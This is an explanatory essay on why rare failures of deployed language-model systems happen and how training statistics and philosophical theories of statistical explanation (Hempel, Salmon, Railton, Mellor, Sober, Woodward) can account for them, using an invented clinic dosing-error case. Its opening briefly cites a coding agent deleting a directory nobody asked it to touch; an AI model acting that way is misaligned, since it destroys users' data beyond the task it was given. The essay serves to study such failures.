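# Explaining rare failures of deployed AI systems from training statistics

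## What is a rare failure, and what about it needs explaining?

A rare failure of an AI system is a harmful or unwanted output or action that occurs in a very small share of the system's uses. A chatbot may answer medical questions correctly almost every time but state a dangerous dose once in a great many conversations. A coding agent may finish thousands of tasks and then delete a directory that nobody asked it to touch. When that happens, the developer, the user and sometimes a court want to know why. Such failures are harder to explain than those of most machines because nobody wrote the system's behaviour down as a set of rules. The behaviour came from training on a very large body of data, and it usually involves some chance each time the system runs. Explaining a rare failure therefore draws both on research into how training shapes AI models and on the philosophy of statistical explanation,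 which concerns how to explain an event that was never certain to happen.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most such systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A language model learns from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, describes such models as layers of connected units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished model is a very large collection of these numbers and contains no line of code that deals with medical doses.

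Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the model is given "The quick brown fox" and should put its highest probability on "jumps", so training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Given "The quick brown fox jumps", training does the same for "over". Pretraining repeats this on an enormous scale for weeks or months. The resulting base model continues a text in the ways similar texts tended to continue in the training data.

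Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly. Here, "training statistics" means the frequencies, correlations, rewards and gaps in what a model was trained on across both stages. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, such as filters, web access and tools, to form a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that contains models.

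When a user sends a message, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, an unlikely token near the beginning can greatly change the rest of the answer. Developers can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature, but in ordinary use the same question can receive different answers.

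In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. This failure is not rare, but it shows that a language model's answer to the same question can vary. The paper treats a base model formally as a probability distribution over text, and any single answer is one draw from a distribution of this kind. A user who gets a correct date on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday may have been using the same model in the same state.

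### Three measures of rarity

The base rate of a failure is the share of uses in which it occurs. If one answer in a million gives a wrong dose, the base rate of that failure is one in a million. The base rate averages over everything users send, so very different situations can have the same rate.

A second measure, the elicitation probability, applies to a single input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* as the probability that an answer sampled for that input shows a given behaviour. One way to estimate it is to sample many answers to the same input and count how many show the behaviour. In one experiment, they drew 100 answers to each query, and up to 500 where very few queries had shown the behaviour. Where the behaviour consisted of one specific sentence, they could instead calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities,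 without repeated sampling. Many queries had elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, including queries that the model refused on most attempts.

The base rate is the average elicitation probability over the inputs people send. Two services can both have a base rate of one in a million but fail in different ways. At the first, every message has an elicitation probability of one in a million. At the second, one message in a million fails every time and the rest never fail. A developer at the second service who has the bad message can reproduce the failure at will. A developer at the first who resends a message that failed will most likely see nothing wrong, even after a thousand tries.

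Aggregate risk, finally, is the probability that at least one failure occurs over a given number of uses. If n uses are independent of one another and each fails with the same probability p, then all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When the probabilities differ between inputs, the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ) replaces (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that p is one in a million. A developer who tests the system on 1,000 responses before release has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure. Over a million responses, the chance of no failures is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. At ten million responses a day, the system produces about ten failures a day on average and would go a day without one about once in sixty years. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of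 queries, and the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries daily. They also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability. A test of ordinary size will therefore probably show no failure even if the system can produce one, which is why developers have turned to methods of forecasting failures they have not yet seen.

The formula depends on independence, which real use often violates. For example, a company's program may send the same troublesome message thousands of times in an afternoon. Failures may then average ten a day over the long run but arrive as several hundred on one day and none for weeks. An investigator could not tell from the average alone whether to expect this pattern or a steadier one.

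### Four meanings of "why did it fail?"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the things that theories of explanation try to account for can be particular events or general regularities. The same entry sets out the view of Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, that a why-question usually carries a contrast with it. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and another is not, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. The two questions can have different answers. Applied to an AI failure, these distinctions give four questions:

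- Why did this output occur?
- Why did it occur rather than a harmless one?
- Why do failures of this kind occur at all?
- Why do they occur at this rate?

An invented case shows how widely the answers can differ. A chain of clinics runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines. A mother copies a dose from a bottle as "5.0ml" and asks whether she has read it correctly, and the assistant tells her the dose is 50 ml. Suppose investigators later establish all the facts. One message in 20,000 writes a dose with a needless zero after the decimal point. The model loses the decimal point in 2% of its answers to those messages and almost never in its answers to others, so about one answer in a million contains a tenfold error. The tendency comes from scanned leaflets in the pretraining text, where the scanning software had dropped many decimal points.

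If the clinics saved the random numbers behind each draw, the investigators can replay the conversation and show, token by token, how the message, the weights and the draws led to "50". This explains the output completely, but it leaves out the leaflets and doesn't explain the 2%.

The answer to "Why 50 rather than 5?" depends on what the mother is comparing her case with. The same message would have received the right answer forty-nine times out of fifty, and only the random draw separates those runs from this one. But she may be thinking of a friend who typed "5 ml" and got a correct reply. Compared with the friend's case, the difference is the extra zero.

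The leaflets explain why tenfold errors occur at all, but only part of their rate. Cleaner training text might have lowered the 2%, but the one in a million also depends on how people happen to write. If the clinics introduced a form that filled in every dose in the style of "5.0ml", the rate among messages sent through the form would rise to 2%, with the same model and training data. An engineer can therefore know exactly where the errors come from without being able to tell the mother why her conversation went wrong, or replay her conversation perfectly without knowing whether the error will happen again tomorrow.

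Epidemiologists faced this problem long before AI developers. Geoffrey Rose, in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), argued that the causes of individual cases of a disease and the causes of its incidence are "two distinct issues". If everyone in a population is equally exposed to a cause, comparing the sick with the healthy won't reveal that cause, only markers of susceptibility. Michael Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001), a commentary on Rose's paper, uses smoking as an example. If everyone has smoked the same amount, smoking plays no role in determining who gets lung cancer.

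A language model is an extreme case of such a population, since all its answers come from the same training. By comparing failed conversations with successful ones, an investigator can find the zero in "5.0ml" but not the leaflets. Finding the leaflets requires comparing models with different training, or having a way to trace the behaviour back to the data.

Marmot also reports a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer mortality, although 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Similarly, nearly all the clinics' tenfold errors follow messages with the extra zero, but very few of those messages receive a wrong answer.

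The base rate of "failures of this kind" depends on which failures are counted as the same kind. *Historical perspective*, an essay on the social causes of disease, recalls that the epidemiologist Leonard Syme asked not only about groups and individuals but also about what determines which illness a person gets. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a similar variety in how language models responded to short strings of mixed-script characters with no clear request. The models often wrote that the prompt was unreadable and named the right response, such as asking for clarification, but then carried on regardless. Some answers kept returning to the model's confusion, others invented a task, and others repeated a single form until they reached the length limit. One investigator might count all of these as one kind of failure and another as several, and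 the two would report different base rates for the same answers.

### Why look to training, and what makes it awkward

Training is the natural place to look for answers to the questions about the pattern, because it set the weights, which hold whatever the model has learned. More direct support comes from Kalai and colleagues, who argue that the statistical objective of pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account in which the frequencies of items in the pretraining corpus act as a prior, or starting expectation, which can favour a wrong answer even when the evidence in the prompt favours the right one.

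But explanations from training statistics differ from the kind that engineers usually hope for. When a car's brakes fail because a hose has cracked, a mechanic can find the crack, which distinguishes this car from sound ones and made the failure likely. The clinics' model had no such defect, since the same weights, formed by the same text, produced both the right answers and the wrong one. Even someone who knew about the leaflets and had read the mother's message should have expected a correct reply, with odds of 49 to 1 in its favor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern debate about scientific explanation, held that a good statistical explanation of an event gives it a high probability. By that standard, the leaflets do not explain what the assistant told her.

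## Must an explanation show that the failure was likely?

Hempel's standard follows from his view of what an explanation is. He thought of it as an argument, in which the explanatory facts are the premises and a statement of the event is the conclusion. Wesley Salmon, in *Statistical Explanation*, repeats two of Hempel's examples before criticising the account behind them. A crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts do so. These premises guarantee the conclusion. John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. His recovery doesn't follow with certainty, but the premises make it very probable. Hempel called explanations like the one about Jones inductive-statistical. They have this form:

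- Almost all cases of F are cases of G.
- This is a case of F.
- So, very probably, this is a case of G.

Hempel required the premises of a statistical explanation to make its conclusion likely. Under this high-probability requirement, penicillin could not explain Jones's recovery if fewer than half of the patients who took it recovered. Hempel also required that the premises be true, that at least one state a law, and that they include all the relevant evidence, so that nobody could reach a high probability by leaving out an inconvenient fact.

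According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that we understand why an event happened when we see that, given the circumstances and the laws, we should have expected it. A deductive explanation gives us certainty that the event would occur, while an inductive-statistical explanation gives us only a strong expectation.

This requirement still allows some rare failures of AI systems to be explained, because it concerns the elicitation probability and not the base rate. At the service where one message in a million fails every time, anyone who had that message and knew how the model treats it should have expected the failure, so Hempel could explain it. At the other service, where every message fails once in a million tries, no failure could meet his condition, however much the investigators learned about the model. Many real cases lie between these two, such as the queries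 with elicitation probabilities below 1% that Jones and colleagues found. When one of those queries did produce the behaviour, the behaviour would have no explanation on Hempel's account.

### The patient with paresis

The standard objection is a medical example that the philosopher Michael Scriven brought into the debate in 1959. James Woodward (2025) gives the usual version in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a brain disease, and about a quarter of them do. When Jones develops paresis, his doctor can explain it by his untreated syphilis, even though a doctor who had known about the syphilis beforehand should have put the odds at three to one against paresis.

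If the doctor's explanation is good, an explanation can succeed without making the event likely. Salmon also challenged the requirement with arguments that make an event very likely but don't explain it. Someone might say a man recovered quickly from a cold because he took vitamin C, and nearly everyone who takes it recovers within seven days. The premises are true and make his recovery very likely, but colds clear up within a week anyway. Someone might also say a man didn't become pregnant because he took his wife's birth control pills. That argument is even deductively valid, but he wouldn't have become pregnant without the pills either.

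Developers of AI systems can easily make the vitamin C mistake of crediting a change with a result that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a developer adds an instruction telling a chatbot to be careful about doses, and its next hundred thousand answers contain no dangerous dose. If the old version made one such error in a million answers, it would probably have made none in those hundred thousand either. The new instruction may have helped, but the clean record does not show that it did, and the developer cannot use the instruction to explain the record until they know how the system behaves without it.

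### Random processes and relevant factors

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that Hempel had confused explaining an event with giving grounds to predict it. Hugh Mellor's *Probable Explanation* (1976) quotes Jeffrey's example of ten coin tosses that all come up tails, which happens about once in a thousand tries with a fair coin. Jeffrey held that once we know the process is random and know its probabilities, we know all there is to know about why the ten tails came up. In his view, the same explanation would be equally strong for a more ordinary mixture of heads and tails, and the only difference would be a remark that the outcome was probable or improbable.

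Language models fit Jeffrey's picture unusually well. Developers know that every answer is drawn at random, and they can use the model's probabilities to calculate how likely it was. On Jeffrey's view, they have then explained a harmful answer as well as they could explain a harmless one.

But most people who ask about a failure want to know what made it more likely here than elsewhere. Salmon put this at the centre of his account, which replaces high probability with statistical relevance. Let A be a class of cases, F the failure and C some further factor. Then C is statistically relevant to F within A if

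P(F | A and C) ≠ P(F | A).

A factor passes this test if the probability of failure among cases with the factor differs from the probability among all cases. Taking vitamin C fails because the recovery rate is the same with or without it. Untreated syphilis passes because it raises the probability of paresis from very low in the general population to a quarter.

To explain a particular failure on Salmon's model, one starts with a class, such as all the messages sent to a system, and divides it by every factor that changes the probability of failure, until no further division changes that probability. The explanation gives the probability in each resulting group and states which group the event belongs to. The probability in that group need not be high, and the explanation includes even the factors that lowered it. Salmon called the increase in probability "merely a pleasant by-product" of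 something more basic.

Suppose that a system gives a harmful answer to one message in a million, but to one in ten thousand when the message switches between two languages halfway through. The switch is relevant because it raises the probability of a harmful answer a hundredfold, but a harmful answer is still very unlikely. Salmon could therefore use the switch to explain a harmful answer, but Hempel, who required an explanation to show that the event was likely, could not.

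Statistical relevance, however, doesn't distinguish causes from other correlations. Woodward points out that Jones's paresis makes it certain that he had syphilis but does not explain the syphilis. Similarly, messages that switch language might come mostly from one app that also cuts off the end of long messages, and the missing text might cause the harmful answers. The switch would then be statistically relevant without causing the failures. Engineers can check this more easily than doctors can, by translating a message with a switch into a single language, sending both versions many times and comparing the failure rates. They would need a lot of answers, though, because there is only about a 1% chance of seeing even one failure in a hundred answers to messages with a switch.

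Peter Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, kept Hempel's idea of deducing something from a law, but he deduced the probability of the event instead of the event. Applied to the language example, an explanation of his kind would run:

1. Any message of this kind, sent to this model, has a probability of 0.0001 of getting a harmful answer.
2. This message was of that kind.
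3. So this message had a probability of 0.0001 of getting a harmful answer.
4. It did get one.

The third line follows with certainty from the first two, whether the probability is high or low. The fourth line is a note added at the end and doesn't follow from the lines above it. This avoids Hempel's problem of how weak premises can support a conclusion, because the only conclusion is about a probability. However, the argument contains little about why the improbable thing happened. Railton intended his model for irreducible physical chance, so using it for a language model needs a separate defence.

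### Mellor's defence of high probability

Mellor agreed with much of this criticism. He accepted that an explanation is not meant to convince us that the event happened, since we already know it did. He also accepted that an explanation must use all the relevant facts available, including those that make the event less likely. But he still thought that a good explanation should make the event probable.

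Mellor argued that people ask for an explanation when they know that something happened but, for all else they know, it might not have. A sufficient cause rules out that possibility, because once the cause was present, nothing else could have happened. When no sufficient cause exists or can be found, an explanation can give the event's probability instead. The higher that probability, the smaller the chance that the event would not have happened, and the better the explanation.

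Mellor also proposed a test that Jeffrey's and Salmon's accounts fail. He held that nothing explains an outcome if it would have explained the opposite outcome just as well. An honest deal explains why the players at a bridge table do not each get a hand of a single suit. If they did each get one, few people would accept the honesty of the deal as an equally good explanation. In Jeffrey's example of ten tails, the fairness of the coin explains why the tosses were not all heads, but not why they were all tails. Mellor argues that we explain particular facts about an event, and that some of these facts may have an explanation when others have none. An investigator who cannot explain why a model gave a wrong dose may still be able to explain why the dose was ten times too large rather than three times.

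Mellor deals with paresis by distinguishing what a single factor explains from what all the known facts explain together. Heavy smoking helps to explain why Robin got lung cancer because it made the cancer much more likely. But all the known facts together explain the cancer, in the sense Mellor considers more basic, only if they make it more likely than not. Untreated syphilis likewise helps to explain Jones's paresis without fully explaining it.

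For rare failures, this leaves Mellor closer to Salmon than he first appears. Both would tell an investigator to report the switch of language and the hundredfold increase. But Salmon would use these facts to explain the 9,999 harmless answers as well as the harmful one, while Mellor would say the switch helps to explain only the harmful one, because it made the harmless answers slightly less likely. Mellor's view seems better here, since it would be odd for a developer to explain a harmless answer by citing something that made it less likely.

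### Do higher probabilities explain better?

Someone can accept that improbable events have explanations and still think that probable events have better ones. Philosophers call this view elitism, and the view that the size of the probability makes no difference egalitarianism. In *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, Michael Strevens (2000) used the history of physics to defend a moderate elitism, on which low probabilities explain, but less well than high ones.

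In Woodward's reconstruction, Strevens's argument concerns a gas held in one part of a box by a partition. When someone removes the partition, the gas spreads evenly through the box. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of gases from the motions of their molecules, gives this outcome a probability very close to 1, and physicists took such outcomes as support for the theory. The theory also allows the gas to stay where it was, but makes this extremely unlikely. An egalitarian has to say that the theory would have explained this outcome equally well. If explaining an observation well counts in a theory's favour, physicists should then have taken this outcome as support too. They would obviously have counted it against the theory, so Strevens concluded that high probabilities explain better than low ones.

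Hayley Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, replied that biology offers a better test. In the textbook version of Mendel's theory, two brown-eyed parents who each carry one copy of the gene variant for blue eyes have a one in four chance of having a blue-eyed child. A strict elitist would have to say that the theory doesn't explain the child's blue eyes. Yet biologists did not count the low probability against the theory. Clatterbuck argues that they favoured such theories because the probabilities were correct, whether high or low.

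Woodward thinks that Clatterbuck is right about what scientists want from a theory's probabilities, but that she and Strevens both tie evidence too closely to explanation. If a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, a 90% bias towards heads would make each of those heads more probable than a fair coin would, but we shouldn't conclude from this that the coin has that bias. We settle which probabilities are correct with ordinary statistical tests, which don't depend on deciding what explains what. In *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, Katrina Elliott similarly argues that one of the main motives for elitism disappears once we stop choosing between hypotheses by asking which would best explain the evidence if it were true.

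This matters for anyone investigating an AI failure, because elitism fits a natural temptation to prefer explanations that make the failure likely. Suppose a team is trying to explain one harmful answer. Something in the message might make the model fail every time, or the model might fail on such messages 2% of the time. The team may prefer the first explanation because it makes the event much less puzzling. But the team is looking at this conversation only because it went wrong, and in a large enough service some conversation was going to go wrong either way. The team can check by sending the message again a hundred times. If the model fails every time, all hundred answers will be harmful, while at 2% the team should expect about two. If it finds two, then 2% is roughly the right figure, even if the team finds that explanation unsatisfying.

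### Why this outcome and not a likelier one?

Even people who accept that a low probability can explain an event may not accept that it explains why the event happened instead of something more likely. Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, turns this into a formal condition. He sides with Jeffrey and Salmon against Hempel on the plain question of why something happened. But he thinks that questions of the form "why E rather than A?" have a limit of their own. A set of facts X explains why E happened rather than A only if X describes what caused E to happen and A not to, and

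P(E), given X, is greater than P(A), given X.

A fair coin therefore can't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. A coin biased towards tails can't explain it either.

Sober borrows an example from Salmon in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn where 20% of the balls are green and the rest are red. If the ball is green, the contents of the urn explain why it is green rather than purple, since the urn has no purple balls. They do not explain why it is green rather than red, as Salmon agreed. Applied to paresis, the condition also gives different results for different contrasts. If Jones had untreated syphilis and Smith didn't, that explains why Jones rather than Smith developed the disease. It doesn't explain why Jones developed it rather than staying free of it, because staying free was three times as likely.

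A deterministic theory has no such limit. If it is true and covers the case, it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1 and every alternative a probability of 0, so it meets the condition for every contrast. Sober's main conclusion is that a true probabilistic theory can never explain more of these contrasts than a true deterministic theory that covers the same outcomes, and often explains fewer. The probabilistic theory can still be better in another way, because "20% green, drawn at random" covers a thousand draws from the urn at once, while a deterministic account might need a separate physical story for each.

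Sober's condition rests on the idea that an explanation must favour what happened over the alternative. Jeffrey could answer that when nothing favoured the actual outcome, there is no further fact to find, so an explanation can't be faulty for leaving one out. The two positions are compatible if some questions about why one thing happened rather than another have no answer, as seems to be the case when we ask why a fair coin landed heads rather than tails.

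### Explaining the probability instead of the event

Woodward goes further than Sober and argues that no probability, high or low, explains a single outcome. On his view, to explain something is to show what it depends on, and so how it would have differed if other things had differed. Quantum mechanics does this for the probability that a particle will pass through an energy barrier, because physicists can use it to calculate how that probability would change if the particle had more energy or the barrier were different. But whether a particular particle gets through doesn't depend on the probability in this way. A particle that got through might still have done so if the probability had been lower, and might have failed to if it had been higher.

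The same goes for observed frequencies. A coin with a 70% bias towards heads may land heads exactly 700 times in 1,000 tosses, but the chance of that is less than 3%. Other counts near 700 are also possible, so the bias fixes only the probability of each count. For Woodward, then, a theory that gives the right failure rate for a chatbot explains the rate, but not why there were twelve failures last week.

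Woodward still accepts that Jones's syphilis explains his paresis, because Jones would not have developed paresis without untreated syphilis, its only cause. This explanation doesn't depend on the one-in-four figure, so a doctor could give it without knowing how often syphilis leads to paresis. Suppose Smith also had untreated syphilis but, like three in four such patients, never developed paresis. On Hempel's account, we can explain why Smith stayed well, if 75% is high enough, but not why Jones fell ill. On Jeffrey's and Salmon's accounts, we can explain both. Yet doctors would say that syphilis explains Jones's paresis but doesn't explain why Smith stayed free of it. This is hard to dispute, and it follows simply from Woodward's account, because Smith would have stayed free of paresis without syphilis too.

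It is harder to identify the cause of a failure that has more than one possible cause. Woodward imagines that Jones would have had a 10% chance of paresis from some other cause, and that syphilis raised it to 35%. We could not then conclude that syphilis caused his paresis, because the other cause might have done it. Most AI failures are probably like this. In the language example, a million messages with a switch would produce about a hundred harmful answers, while a million similar messages without a switch would produce about one. If the switch never prevents failures, about 99 of the hundred would not have happened without it. By Woodward's standard, an investigator still could not conclude that the switch caused any particular one of the hundred. That seems too strict for practical purposes. The investigator can say that the switch almost certainly caused the failure, and give the 99%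 probability.

His view also implies that statistical mechanics does not explain why an ice cube melted in warm water, only why it was overwhelmingly likely to melt. Woodward openly accepts this, though many people will find it hard to accept. His view is much less surprising for rare failures, because few people who received a harmful answer would feel that they knew why after hearing that it had a probability of one in ten thousand.

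### What the views let an investigator answer

The choice between these views matters more for some of the four questions than for others. The clinics' dosing assistant, which made a tenfold error in 2% of its answers to messages with a needless zero, illustrates this.

Hempel's account cannot explain why the assistant told the mother 50 ml, since the right reply was far more likely even with the zero in her message. Mellor would say that the zero helps to explain the reply but does not fully explain it. Jeffrey, Salmon and Railton would each consider the reply explained. Jeffrey would cite the random draw and its probabilities, and Salmon would add that the zero put her message in the 2% group. Railton would deduce the 2% probability and note that the error occurred, provided that his model applies to such a system at all. Woodward would leave out the 2% and name the zero as the cause, if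 she would have got the right dose without it. Engineers can test this by resending her message many times with "5 ml" in it.

By Sober's condition, the needless zero cannot explain why the answer was 50 ml rather than 5 ml, because the correct answer had a probability of 98%. It can explain why the mother rather than her friend got a wrong dose, since the friend wrote "5 ml" and ran almost no risk. Explaining why the answer was wrong rather than correct requires a deterministic account, which the clinics have if they saved the random numbers and can replay the conversation. But if the engineers replayed twenty such errors, they would get twenty different sets of random numbers and learn nothing from them about why the errors follow needless zeros.

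Even the high-probability requirement is easy to meet when the question is why tenfold errors occur at all. If the base rate is one in a million and uses are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten million conversations is above 99.99%. Hempel could therefore explain why the service produced some tenfold error, but not why it produced any particular one. Woodward would add only that the facts about the model explain why an error was so likely somewhere, which is slightly different from explaining why one occurred.

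The views are largely the same on how to explain why the failures occur at a rate of one in a million. Hempel recognised a separate kind of explanation, deductive-statistical, which derives a narrower statistical regularity from broader ones. Here, one message in 20,000 has the zero and one in 50 of those gets a wrong answer, so one in a million goes wrong. Woodward would accept the same calculation because it shows what the rate depends on. If half as many people typed the zero, the rate would fall by half. The badly scanned leaflets in the pretraining text also help explain the rate if cleaner text would have lowered the 2% error rate. The main doubt is about Hempel's demand for laws, since a regularity about one model and one group of patients hardly looks like a law of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers disagree even about whether Mendel's principles count as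 laws. Woodward's approach needs no laws in that sense, which makes it easier to apply to AI systems.

Statistics about training and use therefore help explain failure rates on nearly every view, but their role in explaining a single failure depends on which philosopher is right. The person harmed usually asks about the single failure. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and that a statistical generalisation is an unsatisfying explanation of an event unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself.

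Miller's findings concern which explanations satisfy people, and those are not always the true ones, but here the two largely agree. If the clinics tell the mother only that the assistant makes this mistake in 2% of such cases, she learns that other people have had the same problem. If they also tell her about the leaflets, she learns where the 2% came from. They can truthfully add that her friend got the right dose because the friend had left out the zero. If the mother then asks why her own message got a wrong answer when forty-nine out of fifty such messages get the right one, they can only tell her about the random draw.

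## What do the probabilities mean if they are not physical chance?

Software usually produces random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The draw that decided the mother's answer was made this way, so it was not random in the sense that physicists take radioactive decay to be. If the clinics' engineers load the same weights, send the same message, use the same seed and repeat the computation exactly, the assistant will answer 50 ml every time. Given all those facts, the probability of the wrong answer was 1, so it is unclear what the 2% describes or whether it can explain anything.

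### Four sources of probability

Probability enters an account of a rare failure in four places:

- the sampling of the answer;
- the mix of inputs that users send, which determines how often the model meets a message such as "5.0ml";
- the random elements of the training run, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples;
- the selection of the training data, which determines whether the badly scanned leaflets are in the text at all.

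The clinics' figure of one tenfold error in a million answers is an average over the sampling and the messages people send, with the training run and its data held fixed. A developer asking whether the next version of the assistant will have the same fault needs a probability that also accounts for variation in the training run and the data.

Even with all four settled, it is hard to repeat a computation exactly. At a temperature of 0, the software always chooses the most probable token, with no random draw, so the answer should never vary, but in practice it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traced the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts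 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers handle several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the change increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

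Both birthplaces are correct, but the eight answers show that an output can occur less than 1% of the time without any random draw. If the rare phrase had been a dangerous dose, nobody could have explained why those eight runs differed from the message, the weights or the seed alone. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are almost equally probable, so at temperature 0 it would not make the assistant choose a 2% token over a 98% one. Still, the clinics can be sure of replaying the mother's conversation exactly only if they recorded the batch sizes as well as the random numbers, or used software whose output doesn't depend on batch size.

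Training is even harder to repeat. Thinking Machines notes that one operation commonly used in training adds numbers in whatever order the processors finish, because fixing the order would slow it down considerably. Two runs with the same data and the same seed can therefore end with slightly different weights. But this variation doesn't require physical chance. A server answering users would return the same answers if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches.

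### Why this troubles Railton and Hempel

The probabilities in Railton's explanations belong to physical processes such as uranium decay. Two uranium nuclei can be in the same state and surroundings, and one may decay in the next minute while the other does not. On the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, there is no hidden difference between them. Railton allowed a probabilistic explanation of a single event only in cases like this: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". He accepted that this restriction would exclude gambling devices, insurance tables and weather forecasts if unknown starting conditions determine the outcomes.

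He also asked what would follow if uranium nuclei came in two hidden types with different decay rates. The familiar law, which gives all nuclei the same rate, would still accurately predict the decay of large samples, but it would be false because no nucleus would have the probability it gives. The 2% seems to have the same problem. It correctly predicts the number of errors across many messages, but once the seed is set, each message's probability of error is either 0 or 1.

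Hempel (1968) describes a related difficulty in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*. He supposes that 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, but that 95% of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. A patient called Jones has both the infection and the gene. Someone could cite the infection to explain why he fell ill, or the gene to explain why he stayed well. Both arguments would have true premises and give their conclusions a high probability, so an explanation would be available whatever happened.

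To prevent this, Hempel required statistical explanations to be maximally specific. Roughly, if the known facts place the case in a narrower group, and the probability for that group is known, it must match the probability in the explanation. Among infected people with the gene, 95% stay well, so the gene can explain Jones's good health, but the infection could not have explained an illness. Hempel had earlier treated this rule as a rough version of the principle that a rational person uses all the available evidence. By 1968 he thought he had confused the question of what to believe with the question of why something happened. A doctor who has just examined Jones may be certain that he is well, but that certainty doesn't explain why he is well.

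For the same reason, a group defined by the outcome doesn't count. Every message in the group of messages that received a wrong dose has the error by definition. The combination of the mother's message, these weights, this seed and this order of computation does count, because someone has to run the model to discover that it gives "50". Engineers can also repeat the combination as often as they like, and Hempel wanted statistical laws to concern repeatable kinds of events. Once they have replayed the conversation, they know of a narrower group in which the error always occurs, and Hempel's rule no longer lets them use the 2%.

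On Hempel's account, the mother's wrong answer had no explanation before the replay, because a probability of 2% is far too low, but had a complete one afterwards. Another parent who typed the same message and got the right answer would have had an explanation from the start, based on the 98% probability, but would lose it when the engineers replayed that conversation and found the seed responsible. Hempel accepted that statistical explanations depend on what people know at the time. Railton thought this was a serious fault, and held that an explanation is true or false regardless of what anyone knows.

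One option is to keep the form of Railton's explanations but drop his view of probability. Cuffaro (2008), in *A Metaphysically Neutral Theory of Singular Scientific Explanation*, argues for this because he thinks a theory of explanation should not have to settle whether probabilities are physical tendencies. The clinics could then use this version of the model to explain the mother's answer. But Railton also relied on his view of probability to choose which figure to use, since at most one could be the true physical probability. Without it, the clinics need another reason to use 2% rather than a probability of 1, the figure Hempel's rule requires.

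### Does the full computation replace the 2%?

The full computation conflicts with the 2% less than it appears to. Suppose the error depends on one token, and the model gives "5" a probability of 98% and "50" a probability of 2%. The software generates a number between 0 and 1, then writes "5" if the number is below 0.98 and "50" otherwise. In the mother's case the number was 0.991, so the software wrote "50".

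The complete explanation of her answer is that 0.991 is above 0.98. The 0.991 came from the seed. The 0.98 boundary came from the weights and her message, and it is the same fact as the 2%. The complete explanation therefore contains the statistical one and adds only the seed's number. That number explains why her own run went wrong, but the next parent's message will get a new one. The friend who typed "5 ml" would still have got the right dose with 0.991, because the boundary for her message was almost at 1. Engineers who want to know about the next parent or the friend need the boundary.

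If the clinics replaced their generator with a device that takes its numbers from radioactive decay, the 2% would be a real chance by Railton's standard, and he could use it to explain the mother's answer. But the errors would still occur at the same rate, follow the same kind of message and disappear with the same repairs. The engineers would lose only the explanation of why 0.991 came up, because they could still save the number but could no longer trace it to a seed. It would be strange if this change were what made the 2% explanatory.

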